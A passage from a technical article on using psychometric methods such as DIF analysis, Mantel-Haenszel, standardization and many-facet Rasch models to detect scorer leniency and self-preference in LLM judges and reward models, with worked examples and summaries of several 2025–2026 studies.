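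Shared criteria can also link scores for different prompts. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) starts with pairwise judgments of the documents retrieved for a search query. These judgments rank the documents but don't determine the scale or level of their scores, so the paper sets both with a latent-trait model that treats documents as examinees and rubric criteria as questions. The documents for two queries can differ in quality, but each criterion must mean the same thing for both queries. This is more plausible for "answers the question" than for "gives enough detail".

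The largest application is to benchmark results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models and benchmarks on one scale of ability and difficulty, even though few models have results on every benchmark. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, do something similar with 148 benchmarks and 354 model versions. For each benchmark, they fit a rising curve that gives the expected score at each level of ability. In both methods, models with results on several benchmarks provide the link, so neither has to assume that the models tested on one benchmark are as good as those tested on another.

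The link depends on which results developers publish, and Lin and Lin's data contain only 10.3% of the possible scores. If developers leave out poor results, a benchmark will look easier than it is. Different developers may also run the same benchmark under different conditions, and no curve can correct for those differences.

Lin and Lin tested their scale by predicting how models would rank on benchmarks left out of the fit. In their stricter comparison, using all the remaining benchmarks instead of a selected ten raised the average rank correlation from 0.80 to 0.84. Averaging standardized scores gave 0.83, so most of the predictive power doesn't come from the curves. The curves also rank models in the same order on every benchmark, so a model that is excellent at code and poor at languages gets a single ability value in between.

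## Testing whether equally good answers get equal scores

Linking two scales doesn't remove a scorer's leniency towards one generator. Analysts can measure that leniency with the procedure that testers use to look for differential item functioning (DIF).

### The steps of a DIF analysis

Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, demonstrates the procedure on a mathematics test of 31 questions that 755 female and 745 male students took. On question 20, 28% of the male students gave the right answer, compared with 16% of the female students. That gap alone isn't DIF, because the male students may have been better at mathematics. The analysis has four steps:

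1. Choose a matching variable. Briggs uses the total test score, divided into ten bands.
2. Compare the two groups within each band.
3. Combine the bands into one estimate, and check whether it is large as well as statistically significant.
4. Remove the questions that show DIF from the matching variable and start again, until the list of flagged questions stops changing.

The Mantel-Haenszel method, which is widely used for the middle two steps, needs results that are either right or wrong. Reward scores are continuous, but an analyst can choose a cut-off and count the answers that score above it. Suppose 400 answers from each of A and B fall into two quality bands.

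| Quality band | A, above cut-off | A, below | B, above cut-off | B, below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40 | 60 | 75 | 225 |
| Upper | 225 | 75 | 60 | 40 |

If $a_k$, $b_k$, $c_k$ and $d_k$ are the four counts in band $k$, in the order of the columns, and $n_k$ is their total, the combined odds ratio is

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_k a_k d_k/n_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k/n_k}.$$

Overall, 66% of A's answers and 34% of B's score above the cut-off, an odds ratio of 3.9. Much of that difference comes from A having more answers in the upper band. The odds ratio is 2 within each band, and the combined estimate is also 2. The odds of scoring above the cut-off are therefore twice as high for an answer from A as for an equally good answer from B.

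Educational Testing Service converts this ratio to $\Delta=-2.35\ln\hat\alpha$. It treats DIF as negligible if $|\Delta|$ is below 1, moderate between 1 and 1.5, and large above 1.5. A's advantage in the example has $|\Delta|=1.6$, so it would count as large. Question 20 of the mathematics test had a moderate value of 1.45. Question 3 also had a significant result ($p=0.02$), but its value of 0.72 was negligible. With thousands of reward scores, even a trivial offset will be statistically significant, so a more useful threshold is the smallest offset that would change a decision, such as which of two generators ranks first.

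The standardization method doesn't need a cut-off. It takes the difference between the two groups' average scores in each band and averages these differences:

$$D=\sum_k w_k\,(\bar s_{A,k}-\bar s_{B,k}).$$

Each weight $w_k$ is the share of one group's answers that fall in band $k$. In the table, A's answers clear the cut-off 15 percentage points more often in both bands, so $D$ is 15 points whichever group's shares are used as weights. The same formula also works on average rewards, which keep information that a cut-off discards.

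The last step, which testers call purification, addresses a circular problem. Halpin (2025), in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, explains that analysts need unbiased questions as anchors, but can identify them only by testing for bias. Purification stops controlling false alarms when about a quarter or more of the questions favour the same group. Halpin's alternative treats biased questions as outliers and gives them little or no weight when estimating the link between the groups. Its estimate stays within bounds as long as fewer than half of the questions are biased. Beyond that point, the method can mistake fair questions for biased ones. For example, if a judge marks ten criteria and seven of them favour A by the same amount, the three fair ones will look biased against A.

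Detecting DIF doesn't show what causes it. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) tested benchmark questions for DIF between families of language models, then looked for content features that might explain it. Two language models annotated the questions for ten features, and none of the features passed the paper's tests with both sets of annotations. The largest difference, for spatial or temporal content, was 9.6 percentage points with one model's annotations and 0.8 with the other's. The paper also warns that low DIF in some questions doesn't justify removing the others. One family may do better on a question because it has a skill that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

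### Offsets that change with quality

For continuous rewards, a regression can do the whole comparison at once. Let $q$ be the quality of an answer, measured from some convenient midpoint, and let $g$ be 1 for answers from A and 0 for answers from B. The model is

$$s=\beta_0+\beta_1 q+\beta_2 g+\beta_3\,qg+\varepsilon.$$

The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the offset at the midpoint, and $\beta_3$ is how much the offset grows with each point of quality. Briggs describes the same approach for right-or-wrong questions, using logistic regression. The analyst fits the model with quality alone, then adds the group, then adds the product of quality and group. The offset is uniform if only adding the group improves the fit, and nonuniform if adding the product improves it too. On question 20, adding the group significantly improved the fit ($p<0.0001$), but adding the product did not ($p=0.96$).

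The reward model's leniency towards a generator can vary with answer quality, and the average doesn't show this. Suppose A's answers are divided equally among three quality bands, and the reward model's leniency is 0.2 in the first band, 0.6 in the second and 1.0 in the third. The average leniency is 0.6, as in the running example.

| Quality | Score of an answer from B | Score of an answer from A | A's score minus 0.6 | Remaining error |
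|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 3.8 | +0.4 |

Subtracting 0.6 corrects A's average exactly, from 3.0 to 2.4, but it makes A's weakest answers look 0.4 worse than they are and its strongest answers 0.4 better. The error is harmless in a leaderboard built from these same answers, but it matters when a developer picks the best answer to each prompt, because an answer from A with a quality of 3.4 would beat one from B with a quality of 3.7.

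With 2.4 as the midpoint, the regression gives $\beta_2=0.6$ and $\beta_3=0.4$. If the analyst forgets to subtract the midpoint, $\beta_2$ becomes the offset at a quality of zero, which is −0.36, and the reward model seems harsh on A. The standardization method can mislead in a similar way, because correcting A's average requires weighting the three differences by A's own mix of answers. Suppose 50% of B's answers are in the lowest band, 40% in the middle and 10% in the highest, for an average quality of 2.0. Weighting by B's answers gives a leniency of 0.44 instead of 0.6.

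Leniency can also vary between kinds of prompt, as it did in CHARM, so the regression may need separate offsets for each kind. Estimating each additional offset requires more graded answers.

### Three ways to get a false result

If an analyst matches answers on the reward score being tested, A and B necessarily have equal scores in every band, so the estimated leniency is always zero. On a test with 31 questions, the total score can be used for matching because a suspect question contributes little to it. A reward model is in effect a test with one question, so its matching variable has to come from somewhere else.

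A panel of judges solves only part of the problem if the suspect judge belongs to it. Suppose one of five judges adds 0.6 to A's marks and the other four are neutral. The panel's average for A's answers is then 0.12 too high, so the judge's leniency is estimated at 0.48 instead of 0.6. Spiliopoulou and colleagues guard against this in a check that replaces their human marks with marks from language models. They measure quality by the average mark from judges of one family, and use that average only for answers that other families wrote.

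**Noise in human grades.** Matching answers on noisy grades distorts the estimate of leniency. Let $\rho$ be the reliability of the grades, meaning the share of the variation among one generator's grades that reflects real quality, and let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the two generators' average quality. Under Kelley's formula, two answers with the same grade, one from A and one from B, differ in expected quality by $(1-\rho)(\mu_A-\mu_B)$. If $\rho=0.7$ and $\mu_A-\mu_B=0.4$, the difference is 0.12. If the reward also rises by one point for each point of quality, a reward model with no leniency will appear to favour A by 0.12, and a true leniency of 0.6 towards A will appear to be 0.72.

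The error always favours the better generator, so a strong model that judges its own answers may appear to overrate them, and a weak one to underrate them. One way to avoid this is to subtract average grades from average rewards instead of matching individual answers, because random errors largely cancel in an average. This method requires grades in the same unit as the rewards.

Another remedy is a second, independent grade. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used one to check whether judges are stricter on good essays than on bad ones. Sunkavalli preregistered the study's main hypotheses, but this check was exploratory. On a set of Brazilian practice essays marked out of 1,000, twelve language-model judges gave the weakest fifth an average of 62 points more than human markers did, and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points less. Noise in the human marks would create the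 same pattern, because some essays with top marks were lucky and some with bottom marks were unlucky.

Sunkavalli therefore turned to four sets of English essays, each marked by two people. The analysis grouped the essays by the first person's mark and compared the judges' scores with the marks of the second person, whose errors had no influence on the grouping. All eleven judges in this part of the study still compressed the scale on two of the four sets. The pattern disappeared on one of the other sets and reversed on the last. So judges can be harsher on better work, but an analyst has to check this for each task, and the Brazilian figures are probably exaggerated.

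A floor or ceiling on human grades can make a fair reward model seem biased. Suppose human graders give a 5, the highest grade, to every answer with a quality above 4.5. Generator A's answers have an average quality of 4.4 and generator B's 4.0, both with a standard deviation of 1. Among the answers graded 5, A's then have an average quality of 5.26 and B's 5.14. A reward model's scores have no ceiling and can reflect that difference, so even a fair model will seem to favour A among answers with equal grades.

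A ceiling on the scorer's side makes a constant leniency look like one that fades as quality rises. If a judge marks out of 5 and adds 0.6 to A's answers, an answer with a quality of 4.0 gets 4.6, but one with a quality of 4.8 gets 5.0 instead of 5.4. Analysts should check how many answers get the top mark before interpreting the product term in the regression. They can also use an ordered logistic regression, which treats marks as ordered categories instead of equally spaced numbers.

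### Do judges favour their own answers?

The most studied case of this kind of bias is self-preference, in which a judge favors its own answers or those of models from the same family. *Rating the Raters* uses the general term, differential rater functioning, for cases where a rater's severity depends on the group being rated. It found that the group an online comment was aimed at affected language models' ratings differently from people's.

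Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human marks to match answers for quality. Nine language models answered 596 prompts and then judged all 5,364 answers on up to six qualities. After adjusting for the human marks, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than expected. The older Claude models showed almost no such preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly than others. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size.

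Some of this could come from noise in the human marks, which would make strong models appear to favour their own answers and weak models appear to underrate theirs. If a strong model's answers were 0.04 better than the rest and the marks had a reliability of 0.5, the false offset would be 0.02 with a slope of 1. But the results were similar when averages of model judges replaced the human marks. They also held after controlling for length and in an ordered logistic regression, which makes the ceiling an unlikely explanation. The main regression has no product term, so it can't show whether a judge's self-preference depends on the quality of its answer.

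Other studies avoid the need for a quality measure by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same answer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge pairs of answers written by two different families. Every family judged every pairing on 194 prompts in both orders, which made 9,312 judgments. If $P(j,c)$ is the average support that judge $j$ gives to answers from family $c$, with a win counting as 1 and a tie as 0.5, the model is

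$$P(j,c)=0.5+b_c+\gamma_{jc}.$$

Here $b_c$ is the general strength of family $c$, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support it gets from judge $j$. A measure of bias that compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others also reflects answer strength, because it includes $b_c$. By this measure, Qwen favoured itself by 16 percentage points and Yi not at all, but Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. Across the four families, the measure had a correlation of 0.95 with answer strength.

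Awuni and colleagues instead keep the answers fixed and change the judge. Yi's answers got 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other judges, a lift of 7.6 points. The lift was 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Qwen and 8.4 for Gemma, and the average across all four was 6.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. About a quarter of the average lift comes from the other judges, because support in each pair adds up to 1. When the Llama judge gives Llama's answers extra support over Yi's, it lowers Yi's support from outside judges. A judge's own extra support for its family is therefore about 5 points.

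Two human annotators agreed on the better answer, or on a tie, in 266 pairs. Adding their verdicts to the analysis of the 248 pairs with complete data left the family effect almost unchanged. The judges picked a different winner in 55% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and Gemma did so in 79%. Awuni and colleagues count these pairs as ties, which removes the effect of order but also hides any family preference in them, so the true lift may be larger.

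When judges give scores instead of choosing between answers, an analyst also has to correct for how harshly each judge marks. *K-Bench* does this with a double difference. Three judges scored the work of nine models on 178 scientific tasks from 0 to 10, and two of the judges were also contestants. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own work an average of 7.90 and the other eight models 5.05, a gap of 2.85. The same gap was 2.02 in the other two judges' scores. The difference of 0.83 is Sol's estimated self-preference, and it is about twice Sol's 0.42-point lead over the second-placed model, Claude Opus 5. The estimate for Grok 4.5, the other contestant judge, was only 0.11.

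The double difference assumes that a judge is equally strict at every level of quality. A judge that was harsh only on mediocre work could get a positive figure without favoring itself, if its own work was excellent. That doesn't seem to explain Sol's result, because Sol was harshest on the other leading model, Claude Opus 5, giving it an average of 6.40 while the other judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29. Sol's self-preference is still about 0.7 when Opus is left out of the comparison. But no human marked the work, so Sol may have found real faults that the other judges missed.

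Sol also had the largest self-preference in a medical study. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 0.32 positions (Qwen 3.8 27B) to 2.94 positions (GPT-5.6 Sol). Sol placed its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges placed them at about 4.7.

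A judge can raise its own answers only as far as first place, which limits these figures. The other judges already placed Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one position, and it raised them by 0.97. Sol's figure is three times as large, but this doesn't show that Sol is three times as biased.

The choice of measure can even reverse the result. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 positions higher. Terra must therefore have marked its competitors' answers down even more. Ranking removes the effect of this general severity, but comparing scores doesn't. Neither measure establishes which judges are right about the answers, and the doctors' review that could help settle this is incomplete.

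### Results that find little or no self-preference

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then rated their own and one another's sets from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher ratings on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but most other judges also rated its sets highly. The models' apparent preference for their own sets mostly vanished after adjustment.

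A regression that adjusted for the quality of the sets and the severity of the judges put the average self-preference at 0.18 points. Two judges used just two adjacent categories for nearly all their ratings. Excluding them reduced the estimate to 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. The regression assumes that quality affects every judge's ratings equally strongly. A judge that rates almost everything the same will rate its own weak sets higher than other judges do, which looks like self-preference even if the judge treats all weak sets alike.

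Another version of the regression kept all ten judges and let self-preference differ between them. The average effect was again not significant, but self-preference varied a good deal from judge to judge, so an average near zero can include judges that favour themselves and others that do the opposite. The models hadn't written the sentences they judged, so a preference for their own writing style could not affect the ratings.

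Style could have an effect in the data behind Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. In experiments by Laurito and colleagues, five language models chose between a human's description of a product, research paper or film and one by a language model. The same five models had written the model descriptions. Żatuchin models the share of choices that went to the text of writer $i$ when model $j$ was choosing as

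$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+\gamma\,[i=j]+e_{ij},$$

where the bracket is 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise. Across 21,828 choices, the own-model premium $\gamma$ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To test it, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as each writer's own model in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these assignments, including the real one, gave a premium at least as large, so the result could easily be chance.

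A regression on the individual choices would have led to the opposite conclusion, with a $z$ value of 3.9. But the shares varied about four times as much between combinations of writer and chooser as random variation in individual choices would explain, so choices by the same five models can't be treated as independent tests of whether models favour themselves. Adding models improves the chance of detecting a premium more than adding choices does. With five models, raising the number of choices per combination from 200 to 3,000 increases the chance of detecting a 5-point premium from 66% to 85%. With eight models and only 200 choices per combination, the chance is 86%.

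The conflict with the family study is smaller than it looks. The upper end of Żatuchin's interval, 4.6 points, is close to the 5 points of extra support that Awuni and colleagues found. The tasks differ too, since one set of judges compared a model's text with a human's and the other compared two models' texts. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the question bears on its business, but the data are public.)

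The judges' shared preference for GPT-4's text was much larger than any extra preference a judge had for its own model's text. All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. If people's choices are the standard, every judge was too lenient towards GPT-4's text, and comparing the judges with one another would not reveal it.

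Żatuchin's survey of other studies supports neither the claim that models generally favour their own answers when judging nor the claim that they don't. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that when strong judges preferred their own answers on tasks with checkable answers, they were mostly justified, because those answers were correct. Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers and found that eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other model's. Applying the same correction to all self-judging models would therefore be wrong for many of them, so evaluators need to test each judge separately.

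All of these studies are of judges. A reward model usually doesn't write answers, but developers build it from a language model, so it could favour text from that model's family. Researchers could use the same designs to test whether it does.

### What causes the offset

A DIF analysis can show that a scorer favours A's answers, but not which property of the answers is responsible. Changing one property at a time gives better evidence. Chae and colleagues changed only the label, telling judges that a set was "your own selection" or came from another language model, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The "your own" label raised the average rating from about 4.5 to 4.9, regardless of who had made the selection, and all ten judges gave higher ratings under it.

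Real names had a different effect in the medical study. When Ansari and colleagues showed judges which model had written each answer, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, so hiding names wouldn't have prevented most of it. Removing the marking criteria also made little difference (1.26 positions on a sample of 100 questions), so the judges must have been responding to something in the answers.

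Familiarity is one possible explanation for judges' preference for their own family. In the family study, judges gave each token of text from their own family about twice the probability they gave tokens from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their regression, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They don't claim that predictability causes the preference, since good text may also be easier for judges to predict. A direct test would vary how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed.

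Rewriting answers can test how much style affects judges' scores. Żatuchin reports that Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues rewrote both answers in each comparison into one style, which reduced judges' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. So style seems to account for a substantial part of that preference, at least for the judges they tested, unless the rewriting also evened out differences in content.

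The same method can split the leniency towards A into contributions from individual features. An analyst takes a set of answers and makes three altered copies of each, one with flattery (praise for the user), one with fluff (padding that adds no information), and one with fog (vague statements in place of specific ones). The reward model scores every version, and people grade them without knowing which is which. The leniency towards a feature is the change in reward minus the change in grade. The feature's contribution to the offset is that leniency multiplied by how much more often A uses the feature than B does. The figures below are invented.

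| Feature | Change in reward | Change in human grade | Leniency | Share of A's answers | Share of B's answers | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | +0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 70% | 20% | 0.15 |
| Fluff | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 80% | 30% | 0.20 |
| Fog | +0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 30% | 20% | 0.04 |

Human grades are needed to detect that the reward model overscores fog by as much as fluff, because fog raises the reward by only 0.1 but makes the answers worse. Fog still contributes little to the offset, because A and B use it almost equally often. The three features together explain 0.39 of the 0.6 offset. The remaining 0.21 could come from features the analyst didn't test, or from combinations of features whose effects aren't additive.

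## Estimating answer quality and scorer severity together

A DIF analysis needs a measure of quality before it can start. Testers also have models that estimate quality and strictness together from the marks alone. The best known is the many-facet Rasch model, in which a facet is anything that affects a mark, such as the answer, the criterion or the judge.

Suppose judge $j$ marks answer $n$ on criterion $i$ from 1 to 5. The model gives the log-odds of a mark of $k$ against a mark of $k-1$:

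$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\alpha_j-\tau_k.$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of the answer, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the criterion (how hard it is to earn high marks on it), and $\alpha_j$ is the severity of the judge. The category threshold $\tau_k$ is how hard it is for any answer to move from a score of $k-1$ to $k$. All four terms are in logits (log-odds units). If the quality is 1.5, the difficulty 0.5, the severity 0 and the threshold for a 4 is 1, the log-odds are 0, so a 4 is as likely as a 3. If the severity is 1 instead, a 4 is 0.37 times as likely as a 3.

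Adding 1 to every answer's quality and every judge's severity changes none of these predictions. Analysts therefore have to choose a zero point, for example by making the judges' severities sum to zero or by setting the severity of human markers to zero.

If every judge marks every answer on every criterion, the model ranks the answers in the same order as their total marks. It can change the ranking only when different judges mark different answers, as human raters usually do. Sunkavalli's audit of essay-marking judges had a complete table of marks, and Sunkavalli calls the model a convenience in that setting.

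The Rasch model can also exaggerate differences. Wang and colleagues used their Peer score, which averages empathy and creativity, to compare five large language models. The models met between 69% and 79% of the criteria, and their Rasch scores ran from 6.2 to 12.1 in the same order. A score of 12 implies that a model meets a criterion of average difficulty more than 99.99% of the time, but the model with that score met only 79% of the criteria. Wang and colleagues interpret the wider spread as greater power to tell models apart, but it probably comes from answers that met every criterion, because the best-fitting quality for such an answer is infinite.

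### The same model for continuous rewards

Reward scores have no categories, so the thresholds disappear and a linear model takes over. For scorer $j$'s score of generator $g$'s answer to prompt $x$, it is

$$s_{xgj}=\mu+\pi_x+q_g+a_j+b_{gj}+\varepsilon_{xgj}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall level, $\pi_x$ is the prompt term, and $q_g$ is generator $g$'s average quality. The term $a_j$ is scorer $j$'s general leniency. The generator-by-scorer term $b_{gj}$ is scorer $j$'s offset for generator $g$, and the last term is noise.

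Each reward model has its own prompt shifts, so $\pi_x$ should differ between scorers, but using a single $\pi_x$ for all of them does no harm if every generator answers the same prompts. Reward models also score in different units, so the analyst has to convert the scores to one unit first or give each scorer its own slope.

### What one scorer or several can identify

One scorer's scores determine only $q_g+b_g$, the sum of quality and leniency. Adding scorers only partly solves this problem. In the table below, three scorers compare A with B, and the true quality gap is 0.4 as before.

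| | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality gap | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Leniency towards A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Observed gap | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Departure from the panel | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |

The analyst sees only the last two rows. The model estimates the quality gap at 0.7, and scorer 3 appears biased against A although it is slightly lenient towards A. Raising $q_A$ by any amount and lowering all three of A's $b$ terms by the same amount leaves every predicted score unchanged. Software gets a unique answer by constraining each generator's $b$ terms to sum to zero across the scorers, which means assuming that the panel as a whole is fair.

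A scorer's departure looks larger when measured against the other scorers than against the whole panel. Scorer 1's gap is 0.45 above the average of the other two but 0.3 above the panel average. With $n$ scorers, the first difference is $n/(n-1)$ times the second, so the self-preference of 1.22 positions that Ansari and colleagues found among eight judges corresponds to a departure of 1.07 positions from the panel average.

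Adding judges doesn't remove the errors they share. If the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ judges provide as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

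*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between judges' errors, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even a hundred judges would be equivalent to 2.5. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole set. The paper measures errors on individual items rather than leniency towards a generator, but a style that appeals to most judges would go undetected in the same way.

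### Anchors for a bias that all scorers share

Human or verified judgments can reveal the leniency that the panel's scorers share. If the quality gap between A and B is 0.4 by human grades, in the reward's unit, then 0.3 of the panel's 0.7 gap is shared leniency. The analyst has to keep that figure, which some procedures discard.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tests whether judges favour answers from their own family, using answers by three generators to the same questions. It takes each judge's scores relative to the average for the question, subtracts human scores measured the same way, and then subtracts the average effect among judges from other families. The remaining effects were between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations, and none was significant. But if it subtracts the same human scores for every judge, those scores cancel in the last step. The result then measures only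 how a judge differs from judges in other families, and a preference shared by all the judges would appear only before that step.

Human anchors may also share the judges' tastes. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, treats each judge's score as the sum of quality, an error common to all judges, and an error of the judge's own. The covariance between two judges is then the variance of quality plus the variance of the common error, say 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8. Adding more judges cannot separate the two variances. An anchor without the common error can, because its covariance with each judge is the variance of quality alone, 1.0. If the anchor has half of the common error, that covariance rises to 1.4, and the analyst estimates the variance of the common error as 0.4 instead of 0.8.

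Two imperfect anchors can solve this. Let $K$ be the covariance between judges, $M_1$ and $M_2$ the covariances between the judges and each anchor, and $P$ the covariance between the anchors. The variance of quality is

$$\sigma_t^2=\frac{KP-M_1M_2}{K+P-M_1-M_2}.$$

If the second anchor has a quarter of the common error, the four values are 1.8, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1, and the formula gives the correct value, 0.3/0.3 = 1.0. The formula fails when an anchor has all of the common error, and it still counts any further bias that judges and anchors share equally as quality. It also requires every pair of judges to have the same covariance. Sunkavalli tested a panel of human raters and a panel of judges from six providers, and neither met this requirement, so the formula has worked only in simulation so far.

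The choice of human raters matters as well. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted one Rasch model to the scores of seventeen judges and another to those of eight people, for 1,600 news summaries by sixteen systems. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. Noise explains little of this, since the reliabilities were 0.95 for the judges and 0.86 for the people, and correcting for them raises the correlation only to about 0.41. So the judges agreed closely with one another, but on something the people didn't measure in the same way. Much of the judges' apparent failure came from the five crowd workers among the eight people. Keeping only the seven larger judges raised the correlation to just 0.41, but then replacing the eight people with the three experts among them raised it to 0.69.

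Human labels can sometimes make judges useful even when the judges measure the wrong thing. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) simulates twenty judges who all respond to a quality different from the one people value, then uses 100 or 400 human labels to learn how the two qualities are related. Judges who preferred exactly what people disliked did not increase the error, because the model learned from the labels to reverse their scores. The error grew only when the judges were nearly identical and also partly disagreed with people, and at worst it was about twice that of a diverse panel.

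### Nine language models rating hate speech

*Rating the Raters* is the fullest Rasch analysis of language models as raters. It uses 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from the comment's sentiment to whether it calls for genocide. Because people wrote the comments, the results are evidence about scorers, but not about their leniency towards particular generators.

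Nine language models rated 5,990 of the comments, and the analysis first built a separate scale from their ratings alone. This scale had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the human scale. The two diverged at the severe end, because a comment had to be much more extreme for the language models than for people before they agreed that it was dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. For example, 65% of people but only 22% of the language models thought that a profane demand that an immigrant learn the language was dehumanizing. A high rank correlation can therefore hide a disagreement about where on the scale "dehumanizing" begins, which matters to anyone who sets a threshold there.

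A second analysis kept the human scores and question difficulties fixed and estimated how severe each language model was on the human scale. A more severe rater is less likely to call a given comment hateful. The analysis used 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each. All nine models were less severe than the median person, but by different amounts. Llama 3.3 70B was 1.09 logits less severe than GPT-5.4, so its odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring ratings were three times as high.

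Across 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with a general index of capability. More capable models tended to be less likely to label text as hateful, and among the nine this brought their severity closer to that of people. *Rating the Raters* suggests that changes in training, the spread of reasoning models, or better judgment may explain the pattern. Replacing a judge with a more capable one therefore risks shifting all the scores at once.

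Severity also depended on the order of the questions. With the ten questions in reverse order, the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the higher of two neighbouring ratings fell by 46%. The change was significant only for the four least capable of the nine models.

For dehumanization, violence and genocide, the language models' thresholds had no consistent order. On a working scale, "strongly agree" should be a harder step than "agree". If it is easier, "agree" is not the most likely answer at any level of hatefulness. Agreement statistics missed this problem because raters who misuse a scale in the same way still agree with one another. On violence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 among the models, higher than the 0.70 among people.

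### An audit of twelve essay markers

Sunkavalli's audit, which found that judges compressed the scale on some sets of essays, mainly measured severity, with the human score as the zero point. Twelve judges from four providers marked 977 Brazilian essays three times each, and eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays. The audit made 110,571 calls, including extra checks. Because people wrote the essays, this study too is evidence only about scorers.

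On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the judges differed in severity by up to 219 points. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 189 below. The second harshest was Amazon's small Nova Lite, so the link between severity and capability found for hate speech doesn't obviously carry over to essays. All twelve judges correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so choosing a judge by correlation would not have revealed these differences in severity. On the English essays, the spread was 15% to 33% of each scale, whereas two trained human markers differed by 1% or less.

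Judges' severity accounted for 17% of the variance in the Brazilian marks, and differences between essays on the same prompt accounted for 57%. Another 14% came from particular judges' reactions to particular essays. If generators had written the essays, the generators' offsets would be part of that 14%, which a severity term doesn't correct. Correcting each judge's average with 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160.

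Several of the preregistered predictions failed:

- Sunkavalli expected that adjusting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. The largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, and chance could produce 0.107. The test could have missed smaller reversals.
- Averaging three calls was supposed to make a judge as accurate as a second trained human. It did so on only one of four sets of English essays. Repetition made the marks more stable but left their bias in place.
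- New versions of a judge were supposed to change its severity while its agreement with people stayed the same. Severity did change in all five comparisons, but agreement changed too in four of them.

| Change of version | Change in average score | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
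| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | No clear change |

Anyone who switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two school years would have seen scores for unchanged work drop by 133 points. Re-marking the same 20 essays with both versions would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the Opus shift would take about 100 essays. One provider withdrew a judge, Sonnet 4, partway through the study.

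A closer check did not support a fourth preregistered result, which concerned halo, the tendency of an overall impression to influence the marks for separate qualities. The planned comparison suggested that judges showed at least as much halo as trained people, but it used different essays and criteria for the two groups. When both marked the same qualities of the same essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human markers.

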